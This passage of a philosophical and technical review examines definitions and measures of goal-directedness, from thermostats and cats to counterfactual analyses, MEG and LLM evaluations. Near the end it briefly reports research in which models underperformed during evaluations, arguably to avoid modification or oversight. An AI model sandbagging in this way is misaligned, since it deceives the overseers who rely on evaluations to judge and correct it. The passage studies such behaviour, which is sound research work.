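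Treating force as the compensating quantity does not fully solve the problem. The force on the marble depends on gravity and the shape of the bowl. If somebody turns the bowl over and balances the marble on top, the same displacement produces a force away from the centre. The heater's response likewise depends on physical law and the wiring. To exclude the marble but admit the thermostat, one has to treat the bowl as fixed and the wiring as something that could have been different.

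A defender of Nagel could appeal to timing. Even with the wiring intact, a room can be cold for a few seconds before the heater comes on, whereas the force on the marble changes at the same instant as its position. That is a real physical difference, but it would be odd if having a goal depended on a short delay.

### Goals that are never reached

The theory also has trouble with systems that should count as goal-directed. In *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat is trying to catch a mouse, but its behaviour does not lead to a capture by any path. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. Another critic, Lowell Nissen, called such theories "trial and success" theories, because they let an observer ascribe a goal only after seeing similar systems reach it.

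In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers toward a moving light but overcorrects. Each overshoot produces a stronger correction in the opposite direction, so the swings grow and the machine misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. They regard both the machine and the patient as pursuing a goal, although neither compensates successfully for errors.

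If the theory no longer requires success, it must identify the goal in some other way, since a cat crouching by a hole could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird. The natural solution is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. The cat's crouching is then directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught one, by persistent means, had a mouse appeared. This definition does not refer to goals or intentions, and Tugby considers this kind of analysis the best chance of defining goal-directedness in behavioural terms.

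He argues, however, that it fails in the same ways as a familiar analysis of dispositions. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Philosophers tried to define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck, and critics found three kinds of counterexample, each with a counterpart for goals.

- A fink removes a disposition at the very moment that would have revealed it. C. B. Martin imagined a live electrical wire connected to a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is live, yet no current would flow if something touched it. Similarly, the cat's owner might produce some salmon whenever a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, although until then it had been waiting for one.
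- An antidote leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent it. A bird of prey might be disposed to kill, yet miss every time because its prey casts confusing shadows.
- A mimicker produces the effect without the disposition. David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an irritating noise when struck, so that somebody who hates the noise tears it apart. Scheffler's cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, though it was not crouching there for cream.

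Lewis tried to exclude finks by requiring that the object keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. This rules out the salmon, because the cat would have to keep its interest in the mouse, but not the shadows, which change nothing inside the bird. One could also require that no obstacle be present, but then "obstacle" needs a definition. A list would never end. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of every outcome and every system.

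Finks and antidotes make a definition too narrow, whereas mimickers make it too broad in two ways. First, the definition can assign a second, false goal to a system that already has one, as with the cat and the cream, which is the complaint about indeterminacy. Second, it can assign a goal to a system that has none. A stone on a doorstep, whose owner carries it back whenever somebody moves it, is an example closer to Lewis's dish. The stone would return to the step from anywhere in the village, by many routes and past many obstacles. The obvious answer is that the definition of persistence requires the system itself to compensate, and here the owner does so. This works as long as the observer draws the system's boundary to exclude the owner.

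Tugby does not claim to have proved a counterfactual definition impossible. One option he mentions, from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions, is to require only that the outcome would occur in a suitable proportion of cases. An occasional plate of salmon would then not count against the definition, although a suitable proportion would have to be specified. Other philosophers give up on defining goals by behaviour alone. Frederick Adams and Roger Faber, for example, require an internal representation of the goal.

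Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, and that the counterfactuals are true because the system has this power. A power is directed at its effect even if the effect never occurs, so the cat with no mouse is no longer a puzzle. Overgeneration is harder to avoid, because Tugby would still use plasticity and persistence to pick out the goal-directed powers. He notes that if the required amount is low, most or even all powers might qualify. Salt's power to dissolve would then count as goal-directed.

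### Guidance from outside the system

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock keep plasticity and persistence as the marks of goal-directed behaviour and ask what produces them. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argued that organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and evolution share one arrangement, in which an entity moves within a larger structure. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call this larger structure a field. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. Because the field is everywhere, the turtle can get back on course from wherever it has drifted.

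Field theorists' best evidence comes from experiments on dung beetles. A beetle with a ball of dung needs to leave the pile before other beetles steal the ball. Researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, and those beetles lost their way. Beetles that could see the Milky Way walked in straight lines. Somebody who studied only the beetle's nerves and muscles would miss what was guiding it. Those internal parts are still necessary, as *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) stresses in its own account of field theory.

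Babcock and McShea use "field" more broadly than physicists do. They treat the whole mosquito population in the Alaskan Arctic as a field. The mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds drift toward places where the swarms are thinner. Another of their examples is the sloping bank of a lake, which returns rainwater to the lake wherever on the bank it falls.

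They accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but they hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the ball has very little because it is so simple. They answer the charge that their notion of a field covers too much by saying that it is no more permissive than the notion of a mechanism. The comparison does not help them much, because hardly anybody thinks that having a mechanism is enough to make something goal-directed.

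The appeal to degrees also needs more support. A ball in a smooth bowl returns to the bottom every time, whereas turtles sometimes get lost. If plasticity and persistence are the hallmarks of goal-directedness, the ball shows both to a high degree within its small range. Babcock and McShea rank it low because it is simple, so their ranking also depends on complexity, and they do not say how to weigh complexity against the two hallmarks.

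### Mistakes as a mark of goal-directedness

Some critics think that this account of goals lacks a standard of success and failure. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges field theory, classes that theory among views that explain the ends of living things without appealing to norms. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues make norms central in *Mistakes in action* (2025). They argue that what goal-directed activities have in common is that they can go well or badly. Such activities can happen too early or too late, do too much or too little, or respond to the wrong thing.

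Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting. Its goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss, but the platelets that start a clot have no receptors for injury. They respond to a sequence of three amino acids repeated along collagen, a protein that a wound exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. A marker is distinct from the object or event that the behaviour concerns, but it is either a feature of it or reliably associated with it, so an organism can use the marker to achieve the goal. Relying on markers makes mistakes possible. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same amino acids where there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

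They also use markers to reply to field theory. The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria and at first approaches harmful ones that smell like food. With experience, it learns to avoid the smell. The field cannot explain this change, because the bacteria stay the same while the worm's response to the marker changes.

This approach excludes the marble for a reason that does not depend on a choice of variables. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues maintain in *Biological Mistakes* that the entities of pure physics, such as atoms and inorganic molecules, do not make mistakes. If a lump of chewing gum stops a marble halfway down the bowl, the marble has not made a mistake.

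Machines are harder to exclude. A flare attracts a heat-seeking missile by giving off heat, which is normally associated with aircraft, just as some carnivorous plants attract flies by smelling of food. The missile would fit Hill and colleagues' definition of markers if they didn't restrict it to organisms, a term they stretch to cover parts of organisms and groups of them.

A more general problem is that we can't call something a system does a mistake unless we know what the system is trying to do. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised this problem for Nagel in 1984, using autoimmune disease. An immune system that attacks the body's own cells does so flexibly and persistently, so Nagel would apparently have to say that destroying those cells is its goal. Hill and colleagues answer that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that it attacks healthy cells because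 their markers look the same. But the observed behaviour fits equally well with the goal of destroying whatever carries those markers, in which case attacking healthy cells is not a mistake.

Hill and colleagues choose between the two descriptions by assuming that organisms have survival goals, such as feeding, fighting infection and stopping blood loss. This assumption is plausible for an immune system, which helps keep the organism alive, but it provides no standard for judging a thermostat. If somebody puts a candle under its sensor, the thermostat switches off the heater even though the room is cold. The people in the room would call this an error, since they wanted to be warm, but the behaviour fits equally well with the goal of keeping the sensor at 20°.

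## Goals as what best predicts behaviour

We can predict what a thermostat will do next by supposing that it is trying to keep its sensor at 20°, or by finding out how its switch works. With a chess program, supposing a goal is far easier than working out the mechanism, while with a falling stone it adds nothing. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, built an account of belief and desire on this difference. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

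### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what an object will do. The physical stance uses the object's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores those details and relies on the assumption that the object will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. The prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because somebody has filled it with liquid helium. An observer taking the intentional stance works out what the object ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In chess, this rules out most of an opponent's legal moves, because perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

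Dennett applies the stance very widely. He describes a clam that believes there is danger about and keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. He advises growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett concedes that some of these attributions are metaphors and perhaps outright frauds, but he thinks it would be an endless task to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those that people find it handy to treat as having them.

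Dennett himself raises the objection that his definition counts too many systems as agents, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that the intentional stance gives the observer no predictive power here, because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the observer chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same answer applies to a utility function made to fit a policy, since nobody can write one down without already knowing what the system will do.

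This answer seems to make goals depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything. Robert Nozick suggested applying the same reasoning to Martians intelligent enough to predict human beings particle by particle. If the engineer's knowledge shows that thermostats have no beliefs, the Martians' knowledge would seem to show that people have none either.

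Dennett replies that the Martians would miss "a real pattern in the world they are observing". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have placed the order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Anyone who doesn't know this has failed to understand something about the market, however good their physics. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

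That is a good reply to the worry about observers, but it doesn't exclude simple systems. A thermostat can use a strip of two metals that bends as it cools, a mercury switch or a microchip to turn on a heater in a cold room. A physicist who followed only the particles would miss what these designs have in common, so thermostats have a real pattern too.

Dennett partly accepts this. He is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but says they have hardly any content. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states about heat in particular. Engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice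 only one interpretation of its states was left. Even then, two interpretations may predict equally well, in which case he thinks there is no fact about which is right. On this view, there may be no fact about whether the thermostat's goal is a warm room or a warm sensor.

Excluding the lectern therefore requires the intentional stance to predict better than some simpler description, but *True Believers* gives no method for measuring this. Two groups of computer scientists have since proposed methods. They disagree about which baseline the stance should have to outperform, and the choice determines whether a thermostat that is stuck on has a goal.

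### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a utility function together with a procedure that, apart from occasional mistakes, picks actions that score well on that function in a given environment. Each kind is a class of hypotheses, and each hypothesis has a prior weight, which is the probability an observer gives it before seeing any behaviour.

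Let *D* be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices, using these weights, and let *A* be the corresponding average over all the agents. If the observer starts by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Averaging over a class of hypotheses penalises a class that can explain anything. A class with many hypotheses can give each one only a little weight, so its average is high only if a fair share of them predicted what happened.

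Three informal examples show which systems this definition would count as agents. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict better than the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, since that claim leaves the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level without looking ahead. It would still count as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short, whereas a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. By the same reasoning, a lookup table that copies a chess engine would also count.

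In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a yellow triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of the triangle and to its last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, deterministic devices. Each agent had a map of the grid and the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of *D* and of *A* for each path, so a lower number means the class predicted the path better.

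| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
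| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The triangle's moves along the straight path to the magenta balloon had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent hypotheses and about 1 in 77 million under the device hypotheses, so the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The odds are even higher for the wandering route to the blue balloon, nearly 100,000 to 1, because reaching that balloon at all is hard to explain as a series of reactions to the square in front. Success can therefore be imperfect, as with the mouse that goes toward the cheese four times in five.

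These results fit most people's intuitions, but they depend on which hypotheses are in each class. When the triangle turned away from the magenta balloon and headed for the green one, agents with a single fixed goal predicted its path so poorly that the odds favoured a device by about a trillion to one. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds favoured an agent by hundreds of trillions to one. The triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with a probability of 0.92. But giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either class. The calculation assumes that every system is either an agent or a device of the listed kinds, so it cannot classify the random triangle as neither.

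One could try to avoid choosing hypotheses by including every computable one and weighting each by 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is its program length in bits. Orseau and colleagues run into the difficulty that led Kosoy to count computation as well as length. A device hypothesis can include the planner and the goal in a slightly longer program, which limits how strongly agent hypotheses can ever be favoured over device hypotheses.

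They too consider penalising a program for the time it takes to run, but this creates the opposite problem. The penalty counts every calculation a device makes but none of an agent's planning, so "everything may look like an agent". They suggest penalising agents more heavily, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. But the theory doesn't fix that factor at two, so an observer who wanted fewer systems to count as agents could raise it.

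Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects what the observer already knows. Their approach still clearly classifies many of the cases that are difficult for other definitions. A thermostat stuck on "heat" has one of the shortest possible device descriptions, and no agent description improves on it. The same is true of the stone and the mouse that always goes left.

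### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour by comparing it with random choice instead of with a mechanical description. A goal alone doesn't determine how well the system pursues it, and if they predicted only perfect performance, a single mistake would refute the prediction. They therefore consider every level of success possible for the goal, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

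For a single decision, these model policies all have the form

π\*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′, *s*)),

where *s* is the situation that the system observes, *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of action *d* in that situation, and the sum runs over all the available actions *d*′. The number β expresses competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more often.

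The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π for a utility function *U* is then

MEG(π, *U*) = max E[Σ (log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of actions available at each, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The maximum is over all model policies π\* for that goal. Each bracket compares the action's probability under the model with its probability under a random guess.

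The mouse in the grid has two actions, so *n* = 2. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the model goes toward the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, which corresponds to β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

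The mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The scores given earlier, 0.19 and 0.69, are the same measure calculated with natural logarithms. A stone scores 0 because its only available action is staying where it is, so a random guess predicts its behaviour as well as the model does.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure.

- Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, makes no difference. This is desirable because such changes leave the preferences as they were. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would have given different results for the same mouse depending on whether the cheese was worth 1 or 2.
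- The score is never below 0. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, if the policy is the only optimal one for the goal.
- A system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. If nothing it does changes the utility, every policy does equally well, so random choice is the only model policy.

The measure gives the same result if all the utilities change sign, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This helps, but it assumes that the mouse isn't just very bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

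The score adds up over decisions, so it measures the amount of evidence for a goal and can't be used directly to rank systems. A thermostat that makes one on-or-off decision a minute can score up to 1,440 bits in a day, while a chess player who makes 40 moves, with 30 legal options at each move, can score at most about 196 bits.

### What happened in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Three times in ten, wind blows the agent one square further up than intended. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the top right corner, loses 10 for each cliff square it enters, and loses 1 for any other square. They applied the measure to policies first with this reward as the goal, and then with the most predictive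 goal a small neural network could find.

In one experiment, an optimal policy was mixed with varying amounts of random action. With 10% randomness, the policy scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal that the network found. With 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9. The score for the actual reward was already strikingly low at 10%, probably because the model policies give a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the agent acted randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An animal with a tremor might score badly on this measure for the same reason.

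The other experiment made the goal easier by widening it from one square to as many as four, and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of purpose, because more policies would reach it. The score for the best goal the network could find stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the wider region, so a goal consisting only of those nearby squares predicted its behaviour better than the whole region did.

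The experimenters had computed these policies themselves, so they knew the goal of each one. With four goal squares, the agent's reward covered all four, but the goal the network found predicted the agent's behaviour better, scoring 35.4 against 18.9 for the actual reward. An observer who trusted the measure would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach only the nearest squares.

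### The thermostat that is stuck on

Suppose the two thermostats each decide whether to heat a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and that heating makes as much difference when the room is cold as when it is warm. Their scores per decision are as follows.

| System | Goal: keep the room near 20° | Goal: make the room as hot as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 1 bit | 0 |
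| Thermostat stuck on "heat" | 0 | 1 bit |
| Switch that is on or off at random | 0 | 0 |

The measure correctly separates the two goals, but the broken thermostat scores as highly for its goal as the working one does for its own. Always heating is the only way to make the room as hot as possible, so the broken device gets the maximum score. Similarly, the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese and 1 bit for being on the left. Kosoy's first measure, which also uses random choice as its baseline, has the same weakness.

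The result is worse if the goal may be any utility function. For every deterministic policy, one can construct a utility function that only that policy maximises, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For a single decision, one can also find a utility function whose model policy exactly matches any given mixture of actions. The score then equals log *n* minus the randomness of the system's choices, so it measures only how predictable those choices are from what the system observes.

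MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and avoid it by letting the observer restrict goals to variables other than the system's own actions. They warn that scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs would tell us little. But the restriction does not exclude the thermostat that is stuck on, because the temperature of a room is not one of the thermostat's actions.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict the goals differently. They ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. They tried this in small simulated environments. Requiring sparseness excludes a function that rewards every step of whatever the system does, but it still allows one that rewards the moment the room reaches 30°. A thermostat that is stuck on earns that reward as soon as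 any system could.

Attributing beliefs as well as goals allows even more freedom. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by an environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success there. The description is permissible if the system's policy maximises the chance that the event happens at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. They show that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial, such as one where success is impossible and all behaviour is therefore optimal. A system has a description under which its policy is the only optimal one if and only if it is deterministic. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the formal treatment.

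Beliefs attributed in this way also change surprisingly, as though the system had not yet succeeded, even if it has. For example, suppose a mouse digs for cheese in the dark and cannot tell whether it has found any. If the first hole contained cheese, the mouse has already succeeded and its next move doesn't matter, so its best plan is to act as if that hole was empty and try another. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe the system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that each update assumes it has not yet succeeded.

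They also note that limited memory can make random behaviour uniquely optimal. In their example, the absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. If he continues at each exit with probability *p*, the expected value is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *p* = 2/3, whereas always continuing is worth only 1. A forgetful agent can therefore have good reason to act randomly, and a definition that counts all randomness against having a goal would misjudge it.

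McGregor and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation. They study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agents must meet further conditions. They think it is worth explaining in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent. This is a reasonable project, but it sets aside the question of which systems have goals.

A better response to the broken thermostat is to compare the goal with the best simple mechanical rule instead of with random choice, as Orseau and colleagues do. "Always heat" predicts the broken thermostat perfectly, so the goal of a hot room adds nothing. But "heat if it is cold" also predicts the working thermostat perfectly, and "go to the side where the cheese is" predicts the mouse. In environments this simple, no system has a goal that predicts its behaviour better than a simple rule does. The mouse counts as having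 a goal only if it has to reach cheese in many different mazes, because a list of its turns would then be much longer than "it wants the cheese".

### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard vary the mouse's situation to show that maximum-entropy goal-directedness depends on how the observer sets up the model. In their No Cheese example, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but the grid contains none. Every strategy does equally well, so wandering at random works as well as a determined search. They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless qualified, because it counts any agent as directed at anything beyond its influence.

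MacDermott and colleagues can answer with their proposition that a system scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues present their measure as a measure of evidence, and a score of 0 out of a possible 0 is no evidence of a goal. The example works better as a case of undergeneration. A mouse that methodically searches an empty grid is surely after something, as Scheffler's cat is, but it scores the same as a mouse that wanders at random.

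The cheese-craving stone also scores 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proposition may already deal with it. Their Black Hole Collector is a harder case. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If the only outcome in the model is whether the mouse falls in, both moves have the same utility and the mouse scores 0. If the model also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for the goal of entering the black hole from the left. Both models describe the same situation, so the score depends on which outcomes the model distinguishes, and observing the mouse cannot settle that choice.

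The level of detail in a goal's description causes trouble for the same reason. Rajcic and Søgaard compare winning a tennis match with winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. When the observed behaviour fits a broad goal and a narrow one equally well, the measure tends to score the narrow one higher, because fewer policies would achieve it by chance. CliffWorld shows that the higher-scoring goal can be the wrong one.

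The score has a similar bias toward nearby goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as highly for goals about the nearer thing as for goals about the farther one. If the mouse can affect its hunger only by eating cheese, it must score at least as highly for goals about eating cheese as for goals about hunger. The researchers see this as an advantage, since an observer need not look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. It also means the score can never favour hunger over cheese, whatever the mouse's real goal is.

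Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. Both can smell the cheese, and each takes the other's decisions into account. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A causal model of the pair then contains loops, which the standard method does not allow. Some methods from game theory can handle loops, but their computing time grows exponentially with the number of choices. This limits what an observer can calculate but does not show that the mice have no goals.

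The choice of test conditions matters as much as the choice of variables. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the mouse that always goes right scores 0.53 bits for the goal of reaching the cheese, while the mouse that tracks the cheese with 80% accuracy scores 0.28. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the first mouse scores 0 and the second still scores 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions tested, and suggest that changing those conditions could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

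### Separating willingness from capability

A low score can also mean that a system lacks the skill to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this ambiguity. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's capabilities − random performance).

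Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used its abilities fully. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model that could reach only 17 cm would score 1 for the same average height.

Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately to find out what a model could do. When building towers, the model could measure the blocks, which were between 5 and 10 cm tall, as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers in which the model estimated each height as accurately as it had in that test and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

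Another task was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the model. The last task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each task and number of blocks.

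Most of the models did not use their abilities fully, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then took no more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

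No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but the two leading models scored very highly because they built as well within the full task as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building alone but no better than the other models in the full task, which lowered their scores. Everitt and colleagues found that losing track of long conversations did not explain the drop in measuring performance.

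The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its capability.

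These results support treating willingness as separate from skill, at least for the models of that time in a world of blocks. They are harder to interpret as a measure of how strongly a model has goals because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, they tested only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish promptly, and a model that measures each block once could be pursuing either aim very effectively.

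The method also relies on models performing as well as they can in the separate tests. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which models underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that underperformed when measuring a single block would seem less capable than it was, which would raise its goal-directedness score.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that allowing for capability could deal with the stone and the black hole. For the stone, the best possible and random performances are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which is sensible. But the stuck thermostat can only heat, and it does so all the time, so it scores 1 for the goal of a hot room. That is higher than most of the language models scored for their goals. Everitt and colleagues designed the measure for systems that accept a goal in words, and it is useful for those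 systems. It can't show that a system has a goal, because whoever applies the measure has to supply the goal.

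## Goals as adaptation to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat stuck on "heat" would not change in this way. If somebody rewired its heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep the heater running and the room would get cold.

Kenton and colleagues use this to spell out Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. A firm chooses a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues vary what a system's actions lead to, whereas older counterfactual analyses, such as that of the cat at the mousehole, varied what the system encountered. They also describe experiments for identifying the goal from a list of variables, so an observer doesn't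 have to propose one in advance.

### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph has a point for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second with all other variables held fixed. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable directly and overriding its usual causes. On the icy grid, the direction the mouse chooses affects which square it reaches, and the square affects whether it gets the cheese.

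That graph is the same for a mouse that is pursuing the cheese and a mouse that turns right from habit. To distinguish the two cases, Kenton and colleagues pair each object-level variable with a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Direction the mouse chooses | The mouse's policy |
| Square the mouse reaches | How slippery the ice is |
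| Whether it gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on each side |

The result is a mechanised causal graph, in which arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. Let *p* be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right then finds the cheese more often than going left by

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

With the earlier figures, *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, this difference is 0.4, so the mouse should go right. If the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, or the cheese moves so that *q* falls to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4 and the mouse should go left. A mouse that seeks the cheese will change its policy in both cases, so arrows run from the ice and the location of the cheese to its policy. No arrows run to the policy of a mouse with a fixed habit.

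To alter a mechanism, an experimenter makes the ice slippery in every trial so that the mouse can learn about the change, then records its new policy once its behaviour settles. Moving the cheese once, without warning, is only an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. Repetition also explains where arrows between mechanisms come from. A program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines bases its second choice on what its first choice paid. If we leave the first round out of the graph, this influence appears as an arrow from the machines' payout rates to the program's policy.

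### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary the first. If the second responds, draw an arrow.
2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V*. Stop *W* from affecting anything else, and check that *V*'s mechanism still responds. If it does, *W* matters for its own sake.
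3. Stop *V* from affecting anything, and check that its mechanism no longer responds. If so, it was responding because of what *V* brings about. An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal.
4. Label *V* a decision and *W* a utility variable, meaning a goal. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

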